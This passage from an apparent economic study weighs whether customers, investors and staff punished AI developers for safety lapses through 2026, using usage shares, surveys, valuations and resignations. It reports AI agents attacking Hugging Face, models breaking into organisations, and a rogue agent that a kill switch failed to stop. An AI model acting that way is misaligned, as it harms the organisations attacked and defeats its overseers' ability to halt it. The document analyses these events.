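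Businesses that objected to a lapse could easily have switched vendors or cut their use. Of the firms that use OpenAI or Anthropic, 52% use both, and 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). Businesses that had signed or seen contracts told Kharazian that they are not very restrictive. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use, which a customer can cut in a day. The absence of visible customer departures after OpenAI's lapses is therefore more informative than it would be in a market with long contracts.

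### The boycott of early 2026

At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, just after Anthropic had refused similar terms. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions. The episode comes closer to a natural experiment than any other, because the news broke on a known date and a rival with a similar product had publicly made the opposite choice.

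Customers reacted immediately. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, compared with a typical daily figure of 9%, according to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews in Apple's store grew by 775% and that Claude was the most popular iPhone app from that day on. Claude also had more US downloads than ChatGPT that day for the first time, according to Appfigures, another analytics firm.

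Day-to-day percentages exaggerate some of these changes. The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows* reports that ChatGPT's downloads rose 14% on the Friday, then fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday. If Thursday's downloads were 100, the next three days were 114, 99 and 94, so the weekend drop mostly reversed Friday's gain. Claude's downloads rose far more, from 100 on Thursday to 137 on Friday and 207 on Saturday. Claude's Friday rise probably owed more to Anthropic's refusal than to anger at OpenAI, because OpenAI's deal became widely known only later.

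The 295% rise in uninstalls that Sensor Tower reported means almost four times as many as the day before, but it doesn't show how many people deleted the app. If one user in a thousand normally deletes it on a given day, about four in a thousand would have done so on the Saturday, an extra loss of 0.3%. A week at that rate would have meant an extra loss of about 2% of users. ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*. People who delete the app may also keep using the website or come back later.

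The daily figures cover only the first few days, so judging how long the effect lasted requires slower measures. In Ramp's data on businesses, OpenAI's share rose by 0.8 points in March, the first full month after the deal, then fell by 2.9 points in April. Anthropic's share rose by about 6 points in March, more than in any earlier month. Some of OpenAI's April fall could be a delayed effect of the boycott, if firms waited for subscriptions to run out, but Anthropic had already gained 4.9 points in February, which was nearly over when the deal came. Among consumers, OpenAI's weekly users grew slowly between February and August, which is consistent with a lasting loss but also with the slowdown that had started the previous summer. By December OpenAI had at least 40 million more paying users than in February.

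The boycott probably brought Anthropic more customers than OpenAI lost. It shows that some AI customers will act on a company's conduct when the news is widely reported and they can switch to a rival that behaved differently, which fits the theory's third prediction. But it is weak evidence about broken safety promises, because customers objected to military use. Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause in the same week as the deal, and Claude still gained a record number of new customers.

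### After the Hugging Face attack

The attack in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents directly harmed another company, was a more serious safety failure than any late report. If business customers feared that OpenAI's models might harm them too, Ramp's figures for July and August should show it. The next table gives the monthly changes under the new method.

| Month in 2026 | Change in share paying OpenAI (points) | Change in share paying Anthropic (points) |
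|---|---|---|
| May | −0.1 | +2.5 |
| June | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| July (attack) | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| August | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| September | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| October | 0.0 | +1.1 |

Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) put OpenAI's share at 39.5% in June, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) put it at 39.8% in August. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that OpenAI narrowed Anthropic's lead in September, the month it released GPT-6.

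In five of the six months, OpenAI's share moved by less than a quarter of a point. If one in forty of its business customers had suddenly left, the share would have dropped by a whole point, which would have stood out. A mass exit in July or August therefore looks unlikely. Smaller losses are possible, and some firms may have kept their ChatGPT accounts but moved sensitive work elsewhere.

Anthropic is a poor comparison group for estimating how the attack affected OpenAI. OpenAI fell about 4 points further behind Anthropic in May and June, but only about 1 point further behind in July and August. A difference-in-differences calculation, the method used in the Volkswagen study, would give the absurd result that the attack helped OpenAI by 3 points. The more likely explanation is that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July at a much lower price than Fable 5, and that Anthropic's very fast growth was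 slowing anyway.

### What a better comparison would need

A rival is a poor comparison group for another reason. If a scandal drives a customer from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI loses one customer and Anthropic gains one, so a study comparing the two companies would count the loss twice. If the scandal makes buyers wary of every AI developer, much as Volkswagen's scandal hurt other German carmakers, the study would underestimate the damage. The market for leading AI models has too few developers to provide an unaffected comparison group.

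Late system cards are especially hard to study because the lapse happens on the day a new model comes out. Sales after GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro reflect both the customers who came for the new model and the few who may have left over the missing report, and the first effect is almost certainly much larger.

Comparing groups of customers of the same developer would avoid most of these problems, because every group is offered the same models at the same time. Hospitals and banks, for example, have more reason to care about a supplier's safety record than advertising agencies do. Suppose that both groups' spending with OpenAI had been growing by 8% a month before a lapse became public, and that afterwards it grew by 5% a month among the hospitals and banks and 9% among the agencies. The lapse would then have reduced the cautious customers' monthly growth by about 4 points, even though both groups'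 spending was still rising. Ramp already sorts its data by sector, so someone could attempt this. The two groups might still value a new model differently, so a researcher would have to check whether their spending had reacted in the same way to earlier launches.

Firms that pay both developers would give an even more sensitive test. They can move work from one model to the other with almost no effort or expense, so if they care about a lapse at all, the share of their tokens going to the developer responsible should fall within days. Unlike monthly shares, weekly figures for these firms would also distinguish a reaction to the news from a reaction to a model launched two or three weeks later.

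## Prices, surveys and choice experiments: whether a safety reputation earns a premium

A firm can lose a premium only if it was earning one. The usage data don't show whether buyers ever rewarded AI developers for their safety records, either by paying more or by choosing the more careful developer at the same price. Price lists, buyer surveys and choice experiments are more direct evidence, but most of them measured how much buyers value their own protection, not other people's safety.

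### Premiums in ordinary markets

Rao and Monroe (1996), in *Causes and Consequences of Price Premiums*, used Klein and Leffler's model to predict that buyers should pay larger premiums when quality varies a lot between sellers, when they cannot judge it before buying, and when faults take a long time to appear. By those standards AI safety ought to earn a large premium, but a footnote in the article excepts credence goods, whose true quality buyers never discover. A premium cannot secure the quality of these goods, because the seller could collect it and deliver a cheaper version undetected. A pledge of computing power for safety research is close to a credence good, because customers can hardly ever check it.

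Another of their predictions is that a seller with a famous name needs a smaller premium than an unknown one, because it already has a brand to lose. Buyers might therefore pay a trusted developer less than an obscure one would have to charge to be believed, so a low price doesn't prove that a reputation is worthless.

In 1996, Rao and Monroe could cite little evidence on whether price premiums exist. Nobody had measured them systematically, because researchers rarely know a product's true quality or what it costs to make. Rao and Bergen (1992) had asked senior purchasing executives about their latest purchase. The more quality-conscious buyers reported paying larger premiums when quality showed only in use, but smaller ones when they could inspect the product first. In groceries, *Factors influencing the price premiums that consumers pay for national brands* (Sethuraman and Cole, 1999) found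 that perceived quality was the most important factor in how much extra people would pay for a national brand over a store's own, but explained only about 12% of the variation. Studies like these mostly cover cheap, frequently bought goods. AI developers sell services, often to businesses, and according to a Marketing Science Institute summary, researchers had not studied services or business buyers enough to generalise.

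### List prices

In October 2025, four developers were selling models of broadly similar ability. The table shows the models' list prices and the grades the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave the companies that December.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Company's FLI grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | $3.00 | $15.00 | 2.67 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $1.25 | $10.00 | 2.31 |
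| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | $1.25 | $10.00 | 2.08 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $3.00 | $15.00 | 1.17 |

Anthropic had the best safety grade and xAI the worst, but they charged the same price, and the two companies in between charged less. A customer who sent three tokens for every one the model wrote back would have paid $6.00 per million tokens for Claude or Grok and about $3.44 for the other two companies' models. Part of Anthropic's extra $2.56 might have been a premium for safety, but xAI charged the same extra amount with hardly any safety record.

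A high price may also include no premium, as Rao and Bergen point out. A developer may charge more because its model needs more chips to run, and outsiders don't know those costs. Large customers also often pay less than the list price. Both Anthropic and OpenAI give discounts, but The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic is strict with customers who have used up the tokens they bought, while OpenAI is more flexible.

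To isolate the effect of safety, a researcher could collect prices for many models and estimate an equation such as

log(price) = a + b1 × capability + b2 × speed + b3 × safety grade + error

Each coefficient measures how the price changes with one factor while the others stay fixed, so b3 would be the safety premium. But safety grades are given to companies, not models, so ten developers with ten models each supply 100 prices and only ten grades. Suppose developers' prices typically differ by a factor of about 1.5 from what capability and speed predict, and their grades have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as those of the five main developers did in July 2026. The estimate would then pass the usual significance test only if each extra grade point went with prices about 50% higher.

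Klein and Leffler's theory requires far less than that. A premium of less than 4% was enough in the base case of the worked example. Every developer could be earning a premium large enough to keep it honest, and this test would probably not detect it.

Prices also change too fast to show whether a safety reputation earns a premium. OpenAI raised prices by up to 92% with GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026), and within months it was selling GPT-5.6 Sol at half the price of Anthropic's Fable 5. FLI's grades for the two companies barely moved between December 2025 and July 2026, so they cannot explain price changes of that size.

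### Why business buyers chose a supplier

The best survey evidence for a safety premium comes from Menlo Ventures, the Anthropic investor. In its 2024 survey, companies moving to a new model most often gave security and safety as a reason (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%), as quoted by Willison (2024). The respondents were 600 people who make IT decisions at companies with at least 50 employees, according to Newsio's *Business spending on AI surged 500% this year to $13.8 billion* (2024). Each percentage therefore has a margin of error of about four points, so safety's first place could easily be due to chance. A manager who feared that a supplier would leak trade secrets would also have given the same answer as one who feared that its models would help terrorists, and the first worry is surely much more common.

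Performance ranked highest in later surveys. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and start-ups and concluded that companies switch models for performance, not price. Only 11%, or about 17 respondents, had changed supplier in the past year, so the survey is better evidence of why companies upgrade than of why they leave. Menlo attributed Anthropic's rise to coding, training on tasks with checkable answers and models that use tools, and did not mention safety.

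The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has the opposite stake, since it invests in OpenAI. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the firm's survey of 100 executives at very large companies, who consistently said they had adopted Anthropic's models for software development and data analysis because the models had improved so quickly. Two investors with rival holdings therefore explain Anthropic's gains in much the same way, so their sponsorship is less of a worry here than it would be for market shares.

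| Survey | Respondents | Sponsor's stake | Main finding on reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo, 2024 | 600 | Anthropic | Security and safety 46%, price 44%, performance 42% |
| Menlo, mid-2025 | 150 | Anthropic | Performance |
| a16z, January 2026 | 100 | OpenAI | Rapid gains in capability |
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | 169 | None known | Main worry about a supplier's control is inflexibility, 28% |

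The last row comes from Marshall (2026), *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked companies what worried them about letting a model developer control their AI agents. The most common answer was difficulty using other models and tools, rather than anything the agents might do, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face a month earlier. But the respondents were volunteers, and the leading supplier had changed from wave to wave since spring as the sample changed.

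When buyers mention security, they generally mean the security of their own data. In 2024 a16z found that companies wanted open models, which they can run on their own computers, partly for control, including the security of proprietary data. a16z (2025) again linked large companies' use of open models to data security and compliance. By January 2026 executives were giving data security as one of their reasons for preferring closed models, which the developers run. About 80% of companies were by then comfortable dealing directly with the developers, up from about 40% in March 2024.

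That doubling happened in the same period that OpenAI closed its Superalignment team and several safety reports came late or never appeared. Trust might have risen faster without those lapses, but they did not stop big companies from trusting developers with their data.

### What people would pay for

The most detailed estimates for consumers come from Zou (2026), *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, which surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each person chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option to reject both. The plans varied at random in price and in three features: whether people read users' conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou divided each feature's effect on the chance that someone would pick a plan by the effect of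 a one-dollar price rise, which gives the price increase that would cancel out the feature's appeal.

| Feature | Average value per month | For non-sensitive tasks | For highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

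Users would therefore pay for some kinds of good conduct, at least in a survey, but all three features affect the user personally. Users put the lowest value on stopping companies from training on their conversations, the practice that Zou says dominates the policy debate, so public controversy is a poor guide to what customers will pay for.

The choices were also hypothetical. Only 18% of the users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, although more than 80% said they were concerned about how companies use their data. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. People who don't know a company's current policy are unlikely to notice when the company breaks or rewrites it, even when the promise directly concerns them.

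*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment, with real money at stake, in which participants could bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. On average they bid close to the optimal amount given the losses a leak would cause, and those who chose to use personalised AI tended to bid more than that. This supports the idea that certification can earn a premium. But the label removed all the risk, as the paper notes, and few real certificates can do that. An auditor of a frontier model can report that tests found no serious danger but cannot guarantee that none exists.

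Trust may have a larger effect on how many people buy than on how much each of them pays. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), researchers asked people what they would pay for AI agents that took over various tasks. Each additional unit of trust in AI multiplied the odds that someone would pay a monthly fee by 1.52, which would raise a 50% chance to about 60%. Among those willing to pay, trust made no significant difference to the amount. If trust in a particular developer works the same way, a safety reputation would bring in more subscribers at the usual price, and a study of prices alone would miss that benefit.

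None of these experiments estimated what people would pay for an outside audit, a published safety report or a promise to protect third parties. An older study, *AI-Ethics by Design* (2021), came closer by showing people imaginary AI systems that did or did not have each of seven qualities, including fairness, security and accountability. The systems had no prices, so the answers can be used to rank the qualities but not to estimate a premium.

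The design in *PRISM-X* (2026) would suit the missing experiment. Participants state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants, and the researchers pick one assistant at random. Anyone who bid at least what the service costs to provide gets it at that cost, and everyone else gets nothing. Because a bid affects whether people buy but not the price they pay, they have no reason to overstate or understate what the service is worth to them. A researcher could use this method to collect bids for two versions of one assistant, identical except that an independent body had checked one of them for dangers to the public. The difference between the bids would be the premium for protecting others. A second pair, in which one version had passed an audit of data handling, would measure the premium for protecting oneself, so the two could be compared.

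### Trust in particular companies

Zou also asked users which companies they trusted. Among people who ranked both companies in a pair, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT, 66% put Claude above Gemini, and 60% put ChatGPT above Gemini. The order matches FLI's safety grades for the three companies, but safety probably doesn't explain it. In the study, trust meant confidence that a provider would handle sensitive information responsibly, and people who have tried Claude tend to be younger and richer than users of the other main assistants.

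The views of people who had heard of a product but never used it are a better measure of its reputation. Only 41% of them placed Claude among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini. Among Claude's own users, 76% did. If Anthropic's safety record had given it a good reputation with the general public, the non-users should have known about it. Using Claude may create most of the trust, or the people who tried it may have trusted it already. Zou's data do not show which explanation is right.

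The survey took place a month before the Hugging Face attack and about four months after the Pentagon dispute and Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause. Asking the same questions again would show whether the attack reduced trust in ChatGPT among its users, non-users or neither.

### Whether trust or better code sold Claude

People who think safety sells can point to Claude's lead in trust and to the businesses that kept choosing it when OpenAI's coding tool was about as good and cheaper. A company that lets an AI agent change its software takes a risk, so it might reasonably prefer a developer that seems careful about everything. If that is why businesses choose Claude, Anthropic has a lot to lose from a lapse.

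The other explanation is that Anthropic built the best coding models just when coding became the main commercial use of AI. Menlo dates Anthropic's momentum from the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, with a further boost from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Zou's task data also support this explanation. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks but only 7% of users overall, and people used it much less for companionship than for code. If a reputation for responsibility were the main attraction, Claude should do best in uses where people disclose the most about themselves, such as companionship.

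Some safety work also improves the product, so buyers may pay for it without caring about safety itself. Training a model not to cheat on tests or exceed its instructions, for example, protects the public and also spares programmers a lot of trouble. Wang, Kahl and Xu found that some executives trusted reasoning models more because their answers were more accurate and easier to explain, which is trust in a product that works. A developer earning a premium for that would lose it if its agents started deleting customers' files, but probably not if it published a safety report three weeks late.

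Events in 2026 fit the coding explanation better. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*, reported that OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic in business spending in August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face. Over the year to autumn 2026, OpenAI's share of company spending on direct access to models rose from 27% to 31%, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*. Anthropic's share rose from 40% to 55%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9% without any safety failure on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. Menlo's explanation is that, "for now", "money follows capability".

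## Valuations and share prices: what investors did, and how a private company's loss can be measured

Investors have reason to react to a lapse before most customers do. A company's value depends on the profit people expect from it over many years, so news of a lapse that will lose it customers in 2028 should lower its value today. But OpenAI's shares have never traded on a stock exchange, and Anthropic's started trading only on 19 November 2026. For nearly all the lapses, the only available prices come from private share sales by the two companies or their staff, usually months apart.

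### OpenAI's valuations

The table lists OpenAI's main funding rounds and share sales alongside its lapses and other events. The figures up to March 2026 are ones that OpenAI announced or the press widely reported.

| Date | Transaction | Valuation | Events since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Staff sold shares | $86 billion | – |
| October 2024 | OpenAI raised $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Superalignment team closed; GPT-4o's system card came late |
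| March 2025 | OpenAI raised $40 billion | $300 billion | Deep research came out before its system card |
| October 2025 | Staff sold $6.6 billion of shares | $500 billion | GPT-4.1 came out without a system card; OpenAI revised its safety framework |
| March 2026 | OpenAI raised $122 billion | $852 billion | Pentagon deal and boycott |
| November 2026 | OpenAI raised the first $11 billion of up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Hugging Face attack; OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra |

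OpenAI's valuation rose every time, to more than 14 times its early 2024 level. Part of the rise is the money raised, because a valuation after a funding round includes the new cash. Excluding the $122 billion that investors put in, OpenAI was worth $730 billion in March 2026, 46% more than in October 2025. Including it, the increase was 70%.

### The autumn 2026 round

OpenAI had rarely had trouble raising money before the autumn of 2026. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it later lowered its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, according to a Financial Times report relayed by TechCentral.ie (*OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*). Investors paid in the first $11 billion on 6 November, and up to $9 billion more could follow, according to Bloomberg's sources (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly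 raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). At the start of December OpenAI was still struggling to complete the round.

The investors' reported complaints were about money, and none concerned safety. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, lists unclear accounts and the speed at which OpenAI spends cash. OpenAI's $13.5 billion operating loss in one quarter was larger than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding. Some backers were also annoyed that OpenAI presented the lower valuation as a benefit to them. These investors spoke anonymously and may have had other reasons.

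The correction to OpenAI's revenue could explain the lower valuation by itself. To anyone who believed in September that the run rate was near $70 billion, a $1.4 trillion valuation was 20 times revenue. At the corrected figure of $50 billion, 20 times revenue is $1 trillion. Investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion, or 25 times revenue, which leaves no shortfall to attribute to safety.

Safety may still have mattered indirectly. Landymore mentions fear of a regulatory crackdown after Democrats won the midterm elections as one reason AI shares fell that autumn. The year's safety incidents probably made a crackdown more likely. But new rules would affect every developer, so fear of them would not change OpenAI's value relative to its rivals'.

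OpenAI also postponed its stock-market listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027. Deutscher reported the 2027 plan almost two weeks before Anthropic's shares started trading, although TechCentral.ie presents the delay as a result of Anthropic's listing. California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, also came too late to be the cause. In June, Axios had expected OpenAI's prospectus to be public by the time Anthropic set its price, which would have let investors compare the two companies' accounts (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

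### Anthropic's valuations

Anthropic's valuation rose even faster. Here too, the earlier figures are those that the company announced or the press widely reported.

| Date | Transaction | Valuation | Lapses and incidents since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Private funding round | About $18 billion | – |
| March 2025 | Anthropic raised $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Anthropic disclosed late and thin evaluations |
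| September 2025 | Anthropic raised $13 billion | $183 billion | Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard |
| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest | About $350 billion | None known |
| February 2026 | Anthropic raised $30 billion | $380 billion | None known |
| By June 2026 | Anthropic raised $65 billion | $965 billion | Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause |
| 19 November 2026 | Listing at $83 a share | About $1.5 trillion | Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations |

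Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* gives the June figure. Anthropic's valuation grew about two and a half times in the months after it withdrew the promise to pause. Some investors may have welcomed the change, since it removed the risk of a long halt in sales. But Anthropic was winning business customers faster than ever that spring, which is enough to explain most of the increase.

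Press reports of Anthropic's market value differ because they count different numbers of shares. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* put it at about $2 trillion when the shares opened at $111.50, which implies about 18 billion shares. Two weeks later, CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* put it at $1.63 trillion, although the share price had risen to $122.18, which implies only 13.3 billion shares. The larger count presumably includes shares that Anthropic owes to staff and to holders of its convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Private valuations usually count such shares too, so the table uses 18 billion.

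### Why a rising valuation can hide a loss

Funding rounds are too rare to isolate the effect of one piece of news on a company's valuation. OpenAI's table has no price between March and November 2026. During that time the company released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, its revenue grew quickly, and its agents attacked Hugging Face. The November price reflects all of this.

The terms of a funding round are also private, and a company can use them to keep its valuation up. Suppose investors think a share has a two-thirds chance of being worth $12 next year and a one-third chance of being worth $6, so they pay $10 for it. A safety scandal then makes the two outcomes equally likely, so the share is worth only $9. The company can still sell new shares for $10 if it guarantees their buyers at least $8 back per share, because the average of $12 and $8 is $10. Newspapers would report an unchanged valuation,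 although the shares that staff and earlier investors hold have lost 10% of their value.

Rapid growth in the whole sector makes a loss at one company hard to see. A researcher could use Anthropic's growth as an estimate of how OpenAI would have done without its lapses. At the listing price, Anthropic was worth about 55% more than in its last private round. OpenAI's valuation rose 47% between March and November, so it seems to have lagged slightly behind. But the answer depends heavily on which day's price the researcher uses for Anthropic:

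| Anthropic share price | Anthropic's gain since its last private round | OpenAI's value if it had grown as much | OpenAI's actual value compared with that |
|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (low, 25 November) | 38% | $1.17 trillion | 7% higher |
| $83 (listing price) | 55% | $1.32 trillion | 5% lower |
| $126 (close, 4 December) | 135% | $2.00 trillion | 38% lower |

These three prices come from a period of about two weeks, and the two companies' private rounds took place at different times. Anthropic also had safety incidents, as did other rivals. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by Meta's and Google's models as well, disclosed in August and September 2026. Anthropic's price therefore cannot be used as the price of a developer without lapses.

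### Listed companies that own part of OpenAI

Microsoft's share price is a poor substitute for an OpenAI share price, even though Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and its own shares trade every day. In October 2025 Microsoft put its stake at about 27% of OpenAI, worth about $135 billion. That was about 3.5% of Microsoft's own value that autumn, so a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would have reduced Microsoft's by only about 0.35%.

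Microsoft's stake in OpenAI matters more now. If Microsoft has neither sold shares nor bought many, later rounds have diluted its holding to roughly 23%, worth about $285 billion at OpenAI's November valuation. That would be 7% of Microsoft's value if the company is worth $4 trillion, or 9.5% if it is worth $3 trillion. If Microsoft's daily share price move typically differs by 1.2% from what the market's movement predicts, the difference on a given day would have to reach about 2.4% to pass the usual test of significance.

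| OpenAI stake as a share of Microsoft's value | Effect on Microsoft of a 10% fall in OpenAI | Fall in OpenAI needed to move Microsoft by 2.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 0.35% | 69% |
| 7% | 0.7% | 34% |
| 9.5% | 0.95% | 25% |

Even with the larger stake, then, only a disaster at OpenAI could noticeably move Microsoft's share price. Any move would also be hard to interpret. Microsoft both sells OpenAI's models and competes with OpenAI for customers, so a scandal at OpenAI could reduce some of Microsoft's sales and increase others.

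A shareholder with more of its money in OpenAI would be more useful for measuring a loss. If OpenAI made up a third of an investment company's value, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would lower that company's value by 3.3%. But such companies' shares usually swing more. If they typically stray 3% a day from their expected return, OpenAI's value would have to fall about 18% for the effect to stand out.

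Oracle's share price is a different kind of signal, because Oracle builds data centres for OpenAI and its exposure depends mainly on whether OpenAI can pay its bills. Its shares rose as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading on 20 November, when it announced that its OpenAI contract was fully funded, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. Oracle's shareholders would have little reason to worry about a safety lapse unless it threatened OpenAI's ability to raise money.

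These shares do react when news about OpenAI is bad enough. On 4 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets. Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle fell sharply that day, while Anthropic rose 4.1%, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German stock-market article. A safety lapse that investors thought would drive customers from OpenAI to Anthropic should produce the same pattern. Anthropic had no share price in July, so this comparison can't be made for the Hugging Face attack.

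### Private share sales and prediction markets

Employees and early investors in private companies sometimes sell their shares to outsiders, through brokers or in sales the company organises, as OpenAI did in October 2025. These sales happen more often than funding rounds, but the prices vary because sellers may need money quickly, different classes of share carry different rights, and the company can often block a sale. If prices for the same company typically differ by 10% from one sale to the next, a researcher who averaged 16 sales before a lapse and 16 after it could detect a loss of about 7%. But collecting 32 sales might take months, and by then other news would have moved the price as well.

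Reports on the demand for OpenAI's shares conflict. An adviser to wealthy investors told the Financial Times that none of their clients was interested in OpenAI (Landymore). Sam Altman told Semafor in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), but he had good reason to say this because he was trying to complete a funding round. Both statements could be true if most of the demand was for other companies' shares.

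Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, can track a private company's value daily. A contract might pay $1 if a company is worth more than $1 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and its price is roughly the probability that traders give to that outcome. Suppose there are contracts for $1 trillion, $1.25 trillion, $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, and that after a lapse their prices fall by 1, 3, 4 and 3 cents, or 11 cents in total. The contracts are $250 billion apart, so the company's expected value has fallen by about 0.11 × $250 billion, or $27.5 billion. For a company worth about $1.46 trillion, this is 1.9%. If each price could be wrong by a cent, the estimate could be off by $10 billion, or 0.7%.

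That is much more precise than any measure based on Microsoft's share price. Zvi Mowshowitz used prediction markets in this way in October 2026, after news that Anthropic's revenue had grown by 45% in the third quarter, less than in earlier quarters. He estimated that the news had reduced Anthropic's value by about 4%. The method works only if enough people trade contracts on the company before a lapse, and it cannot separate bad news about one developer from bad news about the whole sector unless there are similar contracts on its rivals.

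### Borrowing costs and insurance

Lenders also price risk. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt (loans it would repay last if it failed) seemed to trade at an interest rate of around 8.5%. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI has no official credit rating, which makes it harder for the company to borrow cheaply.

A moderate loss affects a company's borrowing costs much less than its share price. If a company is worth $1.5 trillion and owes $100 billion, a scandal that destroys a tenth of its value leaves shareholders $150 billion poorer but hardly affects lenders, who can still be repaid in full. If the scandal also raised the chance of default from 3% to 3.5% a year, and lenders would lose 60 cents on the dollar in a default, they would want another 0.3 percentage points of interest (0.5% × 0.6). Interest rates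 in general can move that much within a month. Borrowing costs are therefore a better guide to whether lenders fear a ruinous lawsuit than to whether some customers have left.

Financial prices don't reflect the risk that AI kills everyone. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case, since nobody would be left to collect on either. Insurance premiums might better reflect the risk of lesser disasters, because an insurer would charge a careless developer more. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

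### Staff who leave

Employees often learn about a lapse long before investors do, as OpenAI's safety researchers did with the computing pledge in 2023 and 2024. Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 drew particular attention.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. He had joined earlier in the year because of the company's reputation for safety, and he told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving, according to The State of AI. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, which means he gave up part of his pay. Mowshowitz credits him with prompting other AI employees to speak out.

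David Robinson then left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called the company's safety culture broken. He criticised OpenAI for fixing problems only after they emerge, and cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of this criticism correct. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week, but they would not count as people who left in protest.

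A few resignations can easily be a coincidence. OpenAI had about 200 safety staff in the spring of 2026. If 15% of them leave in a normal year, an average of 2.5 leave each month, and six or more would leave by chance in about 4% of months. Six departures in the month after a lapse would therefore be only moderately strong evidence that the lapse was the reason. The evidence is stronger if safety staff leave unusually often while engineers at the same company do not, or if people give up money to leave, as Coxon did.

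Comparing resignations across companies is harder. A developer that recruits by advertising its safety work will employ more people who resign when it disappoints them, so it will look less stable than one that never hired such people. Many Anthropic employees will also soon be able to sell their shares for the first time, so some will leave in 2027 simply because they have become rich.

The effect on a company's value may be small. If a lapse forced OpenAI to pay each of its 200 safety staff an extra $1 million a year, the raises would cost $200 million a year, or 0.016% of the company's November valuation. Resignations could cost far more if the engineers who build the models also left, or if former employees told customers and regulators what they had seen.

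### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, on 26 October 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages cover risks. According to NDTV Profit, the company warns that failing to manage the safety of its AI could harm its brand, business and finances. Anthropic also says it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict.

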